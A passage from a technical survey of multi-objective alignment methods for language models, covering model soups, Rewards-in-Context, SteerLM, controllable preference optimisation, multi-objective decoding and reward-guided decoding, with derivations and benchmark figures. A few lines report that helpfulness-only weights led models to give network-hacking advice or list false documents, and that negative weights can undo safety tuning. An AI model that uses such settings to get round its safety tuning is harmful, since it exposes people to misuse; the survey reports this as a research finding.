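Several later methods deal with the sign problem directly. Reversing signs is one of many ways to change a model's weights without changing its outputs. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) showed that rotating the query and key matrices together also leaves the outputs unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that any invertible matrix can multiply the queries if its inverse transpose multiplies the keys.

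One remedy is to align the models before averaging them. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) computes the rotation that brings one model's queries and keys closest to the other's. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also matches up neurons and attention heads, which may come in a different order in each model.

Matching neurons also removes the three-output counterexample. If we renumber the hidden neurons so that all three copies use the same one, the parameter leading into it is 1 in every copy and remains 1 in the average. The scores are then λ_i instead of λ_i², and setting λ equal to the trade-off weights gives the best policy. This counterexample therefore depends on how the parameters are arranged, as the sign example does. Removing it does not prove that aligned averages are always optimal.

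*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) merges the products of the query and key matrices, then splits the result back into two matrices, which avoids searching for a rotation. In the sign example, both models have the same product, so merging recovers the original behaviour. When the models differ, the merged product may be too complex for one attention head, so the split is only approximate.

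Alignment matters most for models trained separately. Copies tuned from the same starting model are already largely aligned, so conflicting rewards are the greater problem for rewarded soups. *Bone Soups* (2025) addresses this by tuning each copy on a combination of rewards rather than a single one, and it clearly outperformed rewarded soups on Reddit summaries. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) similarly trains each copy on a mixture of data weighted towards its own speciality, which makes the copies more compatible before merging.

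The remaining weakness is the use of one λ for every prompt and layer. A risky question needs more emphasis on harmlessness than a safe one, where the model can be more helpful. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, compared setting λ equal to the trade-off weights with choosing the best λ for each prompt. Choosing λ for each prompt raised the weighted sum of rewards by up to 13% on a safety task, 19% on an assistant task and 25% on summarisation. On summarisation, the gain reached 19% even for a user who cared about only one reward. A practical method would gain less, because Kong and colleagues chose the best λ after scoring the responses.

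Their method keeps the adapters separate and adds their outputs at each layer. A small gating network takes the model's internal state as input and sets the coefficients, so they can vary by layer and by prompt. An evolutionary algorithm produces 20 or 40 gating networks, favouring those that add the most hypervolume, and the user's trade-off weights select one of them. Because the method adds outputs rather than parameters, reversing signs inside an adapter makes no difference if the adapter's output stays the same.

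With Llama 2 7B, Evolutionary Soups achieved a higher average weighted sum than rewarded soups on all three tasks. On the assistant task, retraining for each set of trade-off weights still did better. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the frozen adapters, because merging can reach only the outcomes that some combination of them produces.

Some trade-off weights produce unsafe answers. When asked how to hack a computer network, the model gave practical advice if all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused if helpfulness and safety were weighted equally. Anyone who has the adapters and gating networks can choose the helpfulness-only setting without any training.

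## Rewards-in-Context: stating the wanted trade-off in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model to follow a trade-off stated in its prompt, rather than averaging specialised copies of a model. The prompt contains the scores that the response should get from each reward model, instead of the description of the user that a written profile provides. RiC needs no reinforcement learning.

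### Training on labelled responses

RiC starts from an existing dataset of prompts and responses. Reward models score every response on each objective, and Yang and colleagues rescale the scores so that those for each objective have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then add the scores to the end of the prompt, each after a marker that identifies its objective. A joke that doesn't answer the question might score −1.2 for helpfulness and 1.9 for humour. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to predict the response from the prompt and the scores. Poor responses stay in the data because they show the model what low-scoring responses look like.

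Given any set of scores, a model that learned this perfectly would imitate the training responses with those scores rather than search for better ones as reinforcement learning does. This matters because most scores in the assistant data cluster in the middle, and few responses come near the Pareto front.

Yang and colleagues therefore add up to two more rounds of training. In each, they draw 20,000 prompts and request the maximum score on every objective but one, for which they pick a random target. The reward models score the new responses, and the actual scores replace the requested ones as labels. The model then trains on the responses that exceed the 70th percentile on at least one objective, together with some of the original data. Most of the improvement came from the new responses, and the filter added little.

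### From trade-off weights to target scores

A user states trade-off weights, but the prompt must contain target scores. The simplest conversion turns weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour into targets 80% of the way up the range of helpfulness scores and 20% of the way up the range for humour. But a user who values both equally would then get targets halfway up each range, which amounts to asking for a mediocre answer.

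Yang and colleagues derive other conversions from an optimisation problem. If z_i is the target for objective i as a fraction of its range, and w_i is its trade-off weight, they maximise Σ_i w_i z_i subject to

(Σ_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≤ 1.

The constraint represents the conflict between objectives. With p = 2 and two objectives, the targets must lie within a quarter circle, and the best choice is z_i = w_i/√(Σ_j w_j²). As p goes to infinity, the quarter circle becomes a square, and every objective can have its maximum regardless of the user's weights. To keep the weights relevant in that case, Yang and colleagues adjust the solution by hand. With N objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum, and each of the others gets a fraction N × w_i of its range.

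The rescaled scores run from about −4 to 4, which gives these targets for helpfulness and humour:

| Trade-off weights | Simple conversion | p = 2 | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4.0 and 4.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 4.0 and −0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 4.0 and −4.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 | 4.0 and −4.0 |

The main experiments used the adjusted rule. The version with p = 2 worked about as well, and both worked better than the simple conversion. For our user, the prompt is the question followed by helpfulness 4.0 and humour −0.8, which is slightly less humour than the average training response has. The model generates its answer in one pass, without a reward model.

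These are extreme requests. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about five of the dataset's 160,000 responses would reach 4.0 on a given objective. If the two objectives were also independent, about one response in a billion would reach 4.0 on both. The model therefore has to extrapolate. Yang and colleagues' evidence that it can do so is from tests with a single reward, in which higher requested scores led to higher actual ones.

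### Cost and results

Yang and colleagues tested RiC with Llama 2 7B on assistant conversations and Reddit summaries. It achieved better trade-offs than MORLHF or rewarded soups on all four pairs of objectives. On the assistant task, five MORLHF training runs took 1,477 GPU hours, and training the two model copies for rewarded soups took 623. RiC took 153 GPU hours with both extra training rounds and 54 without them.

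However, the reward models that scored the results had also supplied the training labels. In addition, RiC started from the base model, while the other two methods started from a fine-tuned model that had become less faithful to the source when summarising. Yang and colleagues suspect that this difference explains much of RiC's lead on summaries.

Two later papers reran the comparison with Llama 2 7B. The table gives their hypervolumes. Higher is better, but figures are comparable only within the same study. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same assistant data as the original. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) used BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and set the reference point slightly below the worst scores of any method.

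| Study and objectives | RiC | Rewarded soups | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, humour and helpfulness | 6.7 | 6.1 | 14.2 |
| He, harmlessness and helpfulness | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| Lee, humour and helpfulness | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Lee, harmlessness and helpfulness | 6.6 | 8.8 | 10.6 |

RiC beat soups by a small margin in one study and lost to them in the other, except on Reddit summaries. It also no longer saved compute, taking 20 GPU hours to the soups' 19. Lee, Cho and Park then scored the same harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, and RiC's front collapsed, which suggests over-optimisation.

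Both newer methods keep the trade-off in the prompt but use reinforcement learning to reward the model for following it. He, Yang and colleagues' Multi-Objective Control (MOC) maximises the weighted sum of rewards and penalises average rewards that differ too much from the stated weights. MAESTRO, from Lee, Cho and Park, uses prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Fixing the mix of training weights in advance is risky, since training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours.

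### Attribute values, target levels and directions

Three related methods differ from RiC mainly in what the user supplies.

| Method | The user supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | A value for each attribute | Helpfulness 4, verbosity 1 |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Target levels for chosen objectives | Honesty 5 |
| Directional Preference Alignment | A direction | 0.8 helpfulness, −0.6 verbosity |

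SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023) preceded RiC and trains in much the same way. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), a model trained on human ratings predicts attributes of each response, and the language model then learns to generate responses from these labels. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes an optional further round of training on the model's own responses. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses prompts in this style as a baseline.

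*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's original training doesn't include a check that a generated response has the requested attribute values. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by sampling several responses and training the model towards a target distribution. By Bayes' rule, a response's probability in that distribution is proportional to the product of its probability without the request and the probability that it has the requested attribute values.

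With Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO), the user can set levels for some objectives and leave the model to maximise the others. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, first fine-tune the model on prompts that state the levels, then apply DPO. They score each response by adding up its ratings on the free objectives and subtracting its distance from the target on the controlled ones, and DPO favours the response with the higher score. Suppose response A is rated 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and response B is rated 3 and 5. If the requested honesty level is 5 and both objectives count equally, A scores 5 − 3 = 2 and B scores 3 − 0 = 3, so B is preferred. If the requested level is 2, the preference reverses, because A scores 5 and B scores 0.

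Guo and colleagues report that CPO beats ordinary DPO on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with an average GPT-4 rating of 7.69 out of 10 against 6.38. But the 7.69 combines the best results from three different prompts:

| Method and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
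| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

No single request scores near 7.69. The best scores 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO, another baseline. The model clearly responds to the request, but the objectives still conflict. Reaching 7.69 requires knowing which objective matters for each question.

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) avoids the problem that some fixed targets are impossible to meet. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking SteerLM to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Such a summary may not exist, and training gives the model no guidance on what to do instead. A direction gives each attribute a weight, so some response always has the best weighted total. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), a response that scores 80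 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity gets 64 − 42 = 22, and one that scores 70 and 45 gets 56 − 27 = 29. The shorter response is therefore preferred, although it is less helpful. However, a direction cannot specify a fixed amount, such as a certain length.

To train the model, Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled five directions for each prompt, generated 16 responses for each direction and fine-tuned on the best one. They ran four rounds with Mistral 7B, each taking about 60 GPU hours. For the first round, they used responses from a SteerLM model because the starting model could not follow such requests. When scored by their reward model, each round improved the front, and the models from all four rounds beat SteerLM and a DPO model trained on the same data. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the final model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. As with RiC, part of the gain seems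 specific to the reward model used in training.

### How closely models follow the request

A model can achieve a good Pareto front even if the user has little control over where on it the outputs fall. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can do well on standard metrics while hardly reacting to the stated preference. Hypervolume, for instance, does not measure which preference produced which outcome.

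He, Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether ranking the outcomes by the balance between the two rewards gave the same order as ranking them by the requested trade-off weights. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. RiC scored 0.91 for harmlessness and helpfulness. It scored 0.78 for humour and helpfulness, which means that about one in nine pairs of requests came out in the wrong order. Rewarded soups scored 0.96 and 1.00, and MOC scored 1.00 on both. MOC also showed no obvious decline on trade-off weights it had not been trained on.

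Checking whether outcomes fall in the right order is a weak test, because a model can pass it even if its answers barely change. The outcomes from rewarded soups were in nearly perfect order but closer together than RiC's, with an average distance of 1.01 compared with 1.31. RiC therefore gave users a wider range of outcomes but less reliable control over which one they got.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) also measured the size of the errors. They asked general-purpose models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length, which fixed formulas can measure without a reward model. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45 on a scale where each attribute runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for random targets. Much of the error came from changes nobody had requested, and the median rewrite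 was about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Errors were larger when a request went against a common pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning directly on the error helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, the average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12. Side effects, meaning unrequested changes, did not decrease, partly because the original model had copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. After training, side effects were about equally large whether a request followed the usual pattern or went against it, mainly because they had grown from 0.22 to 0.32 for the usual requests while staying near 0.32 for the unusual ones.

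### Missing combinations and new objectives

Supervised training is especially weak when objectives tend to rise together. Yang and colleagues tried RiC with two reward models trained on similar data (correlation 0.60) and with the length and complexity of summaries (correlation 0.35). It did not produce a clear front in either case. They suspect that the model followed one label and ignored the other, which would work for most of the training data but not for a user who wants a long summary in simple language.

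When objectives conflict, the model has to respond to targets it cannot meet together. One of Yang and colleagues' test conversations was about getting a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, RiC gave ordinary advice about job applications. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it did not understand, and with all the weight on helpfulness, it listed the false documents to obtain. As with Evolutionary Soups, a user can choose the unsafe setting, so Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters.

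Adding an objective to RiC means scoring the dataset with another reward model and fine-tuning again. This takes less compute than another reinforcement learning run, but a user cannot do it at test time. MAESTRO's prompts name and describe each objective, which may allow some transfer to new objectives. Lee, Cho and Park trained MAESTRO on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prompt to request the other pair. The model covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the base model given the same prompts. However, helpfulness belonged to both pairs, so only one objective was new.

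## Multi-objective decoding: combining the predictions of several models

Shi and colleagues introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD) alongside their case against parameter averaging. Like a rewarded soup, MOD starts with one copy of the model tuned for each objective, but it keeps the copies separate instead of averaging their parameters. At test time, each copy predicts the next token from the prompt and the answer so far. MOD combines these predictions according to the user's trade-off weights, picks a token, and repeats until the answer ends.

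MOD's rule for combining predictions follows from the exact solution for a tuned policy, whereas a soup relies on hypotheses about how networks behave when their parameters are averaged.

### Reading a reward off a tuned model

If model i is the exact solution for reward r_i, the rearrangement that DPO uses gives

r_i(x, y) = β log(π_i(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z_i(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so a tuned model reveals its reward up to a constant, provided that we also have the reference model. Putting the weighted sum of these rewards back into the exact solution gives

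π_w(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × Π_i (π_i(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^(w_i),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π_i means the product over the models. If the trade-off weights sum to one, the reference model cancels, leaving

π_w(y | x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y | x)^(w_i).

So the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to its trade-off weight. Computing it doesn't require a reward model, which is useful when the rewards are secret or, as with DPO, never existed as separate networks.

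Suppose that two models choose between three responses and that the user values both objectives equally.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For A and C, the product is √(0.6 × 0.1), or 0.245, and for B it is 0.3. Dividing by the total, 0.79, gives the probabilities in the table. B wins because both models give it a moderate probability, while A and C each get a low probability from one model. B should win, because if the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, B's average reward is 0.20 higher than that of A or C. Plain averaging puts B last. It is equivalent to picking one of the two models at random and using only that model to generate the response, so it never favours a compromise.

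When the exponents don't sum to one, the reference model stays in the formula with an exponent that brings the sum to one. An earlier method, decoding-time realignment, is the special case with a single tuned model. If that model and the reference model each get an exponent of 0.5, the result is the policy that training with twice the β would have produced, so a developer can change the strength of the KL penalty after training. Trade-off weights can also be negative, which reverses an objective and can undo a model's safety tuning.

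### From whole responses to single tokens

The formula applies to whole responses, and there are far too many of those to list and normalise. MOD therefore applies it to one token at a time, choosing the token s with the highest value of

Π_i π_i(s | x, answer so far)^(w_i).

In practice, MOD takes a weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, using the trade-off weights. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same logits, so a rewarded soup and MOD produce the same text.

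Shi and colleagues also proved that the response with the highest product has the highest probability under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward is at least as high. However, this guarantee applies to the best whole response, and choosing the best token at each step may not find it.

For example, suppose that two models both begin an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and with "It depends" 40% of the time. After "Yes", model 1 recommends plan A in 90% of cases and plan B in 10%, and model 2 does the reverse. After "It depends", both always give the same explanation. With equal trade-off weights, MOD starts with "Yes", because it is the more likely opening under both models, and then has to recommend a plan that one of them gives a probability of only 10%. Over whole responses, the product is √(0.54 × 0.06), or 0.18, for each answer that starts with "Yes" and 0.40 for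 the one that starts with "It depends". After normalisation, the "It depends" answer should therefore be the most likely, with a probability of 53%.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They multiplied its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for physicists who also write. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with words that suit both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author". These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-response product and 0.09 with the token-by-token product.

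Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several answers in parallel and adjusts the weight of each according to how well the models agree on it. In the example above, 60 of 100 partial answers start with "Yes" and 40 with "It depends". After "Yes", the models disagree about the plan, and the products for the two plans, 0.3 each, add up to 0.6, so each of these answers gets a weight of 0.6. After "It depends", the models agree, and each answer keeps a weight of 1. The total weight is then 36 for "Yes" and 40 for "It depends", which gives "It depends" its correct share of 53%. When the weights become too uneven, the method drops answers with low weights and duplicates those with higher ones. With enough parallel answers, the result approaches the whole-response product.

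The correction gives modest gains. On a word-sorting task with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, using ten parallel answers raised the product's accuracy from 26.2% to 28.5%, with margins of error of one to two points.

### Why the models need a KL penalty

The KL penalty usually serves to limit over-optimisation, but MOD also depends on it for information. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four responses.

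| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is the best choice for a user who values both rewards equally. Without a penalty, however, the model tuned on reward 1 always produces A and the model tuned on reward 2 always produces B. Both would do the same if C and D swapped rewards. No method that uses only the two models can determine whether C or D is the good compromise, because each model retains only the response with the highest reward.

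With a KL penalty, β = 1 and a reference model that gives all four responses equal probability, the first model still gives C a probability of 29% and D 17%. The product of the two models then gives C 35% and the others 22% each. The KL penalty preserves this ranking because its slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so the best policy never gives a response zero probability. Shi and colleagues proved that with a penalty that lacks this property, such as total variation, any method that works only from the tuned models, including parameter averaging, can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large margin for some rewards.

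The penalty must also be strong enough in practice. With β = 0.05, the first model in the example would produce C only once for every 22,000 times it produced A. Training would then have almost no opportunity to correct C's probability, and MOD depends on that probability being accurate.

The right way to combine the models depends on the type of penalty used in training. If training used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's responses, MOD replaces the product with a weighted harmonic mean. In the earlier three-response example, this raises B's share from 38% to 47%.

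### Errors in the ingredients

The derivation assumes that every model is the exact solution for its reward, which real training never achieves. Shi and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest gap, over all models and responses, between a model's log-probability and the ideal one. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with how far the models have moved from the reference model, so small errors do limited harm when the models are only lightly tuned.

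The guarantee is weaker for long answers, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, becomes 2 over 200 tokens. The bound also covers only the whole-response product, so it doesn't include the loss from decoding token by token.

Shi and colleagues tested MOD on imperfect models by stopping training early on three copies of Mistral 7B, tuned for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. With the usual KL penalty, MOD averaged 59.5 over five quality scores, compared with 57.8 for parameter averaging and 59.0 for the best single copy. With two less common penalties, MOD still scored higher than parameter averaging but lower than the best single copy.

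### Results on conflicting objectives

The main comparisons used Llama 2 7B. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally gave better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness than rewarded soups or repeated training with MORLHF. On assistant conversations, MOD beat rewarded soups for every pair of objectives, but MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better. MODPO did slightly better than MOD on a safety dataset.

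In Shi and colleagues' main result, MOD achieved 12.8% more reward than parameter averaging when combining helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows the weighted sum of rewards for five of the ten mixes they tested. The last column applies the same weights to the scores of each of the three models being combined and gives the highest of the three sums.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single model |
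|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The 12.8% is the relative difference between reward scores of 0.44 and 0.39. This percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. If every score were one point higher, the same difference would be 3.6%. MOD did better on seven of the ten mixes, and parameter averaging did better on the other three, all of which put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

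The last column shows a more troubling result: in all ten mixes, at least one single-objective model had a higher weighted sum than either method. With equal trade-off weights, the best choice was the humour model, which was slightly worse than MOD on helpfulness and harmlessness but far funnier. This doesn't contradict the theory, because MOD aims to maximise the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. If every model were an exact solution, a single model could beat the ideal combination on reward only by straying further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure whether this happened, because MOD picks the top token at each step and so doesn't define a distribution whose KL divergence they could compute. Instead, they gave sample answers as evidence that MOD stays close to the reference model.

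Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison in *Merge and Guide*, also with Llama 2 7B. The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better). The last column gives the best of the four versions of MAGE, their own method, for each pair.

| Objectives | MOD | Rewarded soups | MORLHF | Bone Soups | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and humour | 8.22 | 8.54 | 8.39 | 9.46 | 10.95 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.22 | 6.05 | 5.84 | 6.87 | 7.18 |
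| Summary quality and faithfulness | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

MOD beat rewarded soups on only one of the three pairs, and the differences are small, so its firmer theoretical basis has not led to a reliable advantage over parameter averaging. It does give users dependable control. For at least 98% of pairs of requests, MOD's scores on both objectives changed in the direction the user had asked for, while the figure for soups fell to 91% on summaries.

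### Mixing models with different skills

Shi and colleagues also combined three models from the TÜLU 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models tuned with DPO, one mainly for safety (HH) and one for general quality (Ultra). Models of different sizes don't share a reference model, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply, and the product is instead the best policy relative to a blend of the different reference models. The mixes list the trade-off weights in the order coding, HH, Ultra.

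| Model or mix | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.68 |
| HH, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Ultra, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.37 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

All three mixes reason better than any of the models they combine, and the last is also the best at coding. Shi and colleagues report that it improves on three of the measures by 7.9% to 33.3%, but these gains are relative to the coding model. The 33.3% gain is in maths, where the mix is worse than both larger models.

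The equal mix scored 21.95 for coding, lower than any of the three models alone, possibly because the models were writing different programs. Combining two working programs token by token may produce one that does not run. Trade-off weights therefore can't be relied on to adjust skills predictably, since giving the coding model a third of the weight produced worse code than giving it none.

Newer models show the same mix of gains and losses. Chan and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to combine two prompts for the same model, with equal exponents. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

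| Task and model | Better prompt alone | Plain average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| Word sorting, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.6 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Word sorting, Phi-4 | 26.2 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| School maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| School maths, Phi-4 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 33.1 |

The product beat plain averaging every time. Averaging whole-response probabilities can't do better than the better prompt, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies. The product can do better than both because it favours answers that both support. But it did worse than the better prompt on maths with Qwen, where the other prompt reached only 66.8%, and it brought no gain on multiple-choice questions. Chan and colleagues' tasks all have correct answers, so their results support using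 the product to combine predictions but don't show how well it handles trade-offs between preferences.

### The cost of running every model

MOD needs only one training run per objective, but every model has to run for every token. With three objectives, each answer takes roughly three times as much computation as one from a soup. Sharing one main model and giving each objective its own adapter saves memory, and running the models in parallel reduces the delay, but neither removes the extra computation. Chan and colleagues measured 1.9 to 2.2 seconds per answer for a token-by-token combination of two prompts, compared with about 0.3 seconds for one prompt. Running the model twice per token should only double the time, so much of the remaining increase is probably software overhead. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten parallel answers took nearly 5 seconds.

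The models must also share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If one model's next token is "un" and another's is "unhappy", the models have no common list of options whose probabilities can be multiplied. Chan and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the smallest unit of stored text. This let them combine Llama, Qwen and Phi models, but an answer took 76 to 155 seconds. MOD requires running all the models, but it is less restrictive than soups because the models may differ in size, architecture and starting parameters.

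### Newer ways of combining tuned models

Xie and colleagues' MAGE reduces the number of models that run at test time. It first uses their earlier method, Bone Soups, to merge the tuned copies into one base model for the user's trade-off weights. Value models then estimate from the partial answer how well the finished answer will score, and these estimates are used to adjust the base model's prediction for each token. Merging the value models into one means that only two models run, however many objectives there are, but it lowered the hypervolume by 2% for helpfulness and harmlessness and by 8% for helpfulness and humour. When GPT-4 judged the answers, this two-model version still had a better front than rewarded soups, which makes it less likely that the gains come only from over-optimising the reward models.

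*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) chooses one model for each token instead of mixing the predictions. A developer supplies a target reward, and Collab selects the model with the highest estimated long-term reward at each step. Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best earlier method that steers a single model. Switching suits tasks in which one model is stronger on a particular passage. It is less suited to compromise. In the example with A, B and C, neither model would rank B first.

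Fixed trade-off weights can also be wrong for part of an answer, such as when a written explanation leads into a program. *DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small gating model to set each model's coefficient separately for every token. The only training signal is whether each model's complete answer to a problem was correct. In one coding problem, models specialised in maths had the most influence during the early reasoning, and those specialised in code gained influence once the program began.

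With three Qwen2.5 models of half a billion parameters each, DLLG averaged 33.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 32.8% for plain averaging and 31.4% for the best single model. But on four of the seven, a single specialist model scored higher than DLLG. On HumanEval, a coding test, the coding model reached 54.9% and DLLG 45.7%. The gate is trained to predict which model is likely to be correct, so users cannot state a preference between objectives. DLLG also has MOD's two main drawbacks, since all the models run for every token and must share a tokenizer.

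Shi and colleagues derive a variant for large models that takes less compute. A developer tunes one small model per objective, then multiplies the large model's predictions by the ratio of the product of the tuned models' predictions to the untuned small model's predictions. This ratio reflects the weighted reward, so the large model needs no tuning.

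## GenARM and PARM: small reward models that guide a frozen model

MOD's variant for large models tunes only small models and leaves the large one frozen. GenARM and PARM develop this idea by training a reward model that scores individual tokens, then using those scores at test time to adjust the frozen model's predictions. The frozen model takes the place of the reference model in the exact solution for a tuned policy.

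### Scoring an unfinished answer

The exact solution adjusts the probability of a whole response according to its reward, r. But a language model writes one token at a time, and an ordinary reward model scores only finished responses. In principle, the solution implies that each token's probability under the frozen model should be multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the frozen model might finish the response after that token. There are too many possible endings to compute this average.

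One shortcut is to score the fragment as if it were finished. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, append each of the ten most likely tokens to the text so far and choose the token v with the highest value of

frozen model's score for v + c × r(text so far, followed by v),

where c sets the strength of the guidance. With LLaMA-7B, this raised the average reward by about 20% over ordinary decoding, although the same reward model did both the guiding and the scoring. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as highly as ordinary decoding in 64% of comparisons.

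But a reward model trained on finished answers has not learned to score partial ones. "You can take both medicines" might continue with "if your doctor agrees" or with "as often as you like", so its score should reflect how likely each ending is. Khanov and colleagues found that even the average reward fell once c passed a certain value. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) report in *GenARM* that ARGS often produced gibberish as answers grew longer. In *Swiss-Knife* (2026), a model guided by ARGS scored 0.684 on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 0.750 for the same model without guidance.

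The other approach, used by Transfer-Q, is to finish the answer for every candidate token and score the results. For a 128-token answer with ten candidates at each step, that means generating about 81,000 tokens. To save time, Xu and colleagues tested Transfer-Q with only 20 further tokens per candidate, but it still took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS.

### A reward for every token

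GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, π_r. The reward of a response is the logarithm of the probability that π_r gives it:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Each term is the reward for one token, and a single run of π_r gives it for every possible next token at once.

Training uses ordinary comparisons of finished responses. It minimises the average of

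−log σ(β_r × (log π_r(chosen) − log π_r(rejected))),

where β_r is a small constant. This is DPO's loss without the reference model. No rater has to label individual tokens, yet the rewards that emerge are sensible. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind", and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be replaced by a log-probability without changing how it compares responses to the same prompt or which policy is best. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x, z)), where z runs over all responses, from a reward r(x, y) gives the logarithm of a probability distribution over responses. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt x, so it is the same for every response y.

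At test time, GenARM picks the next token from

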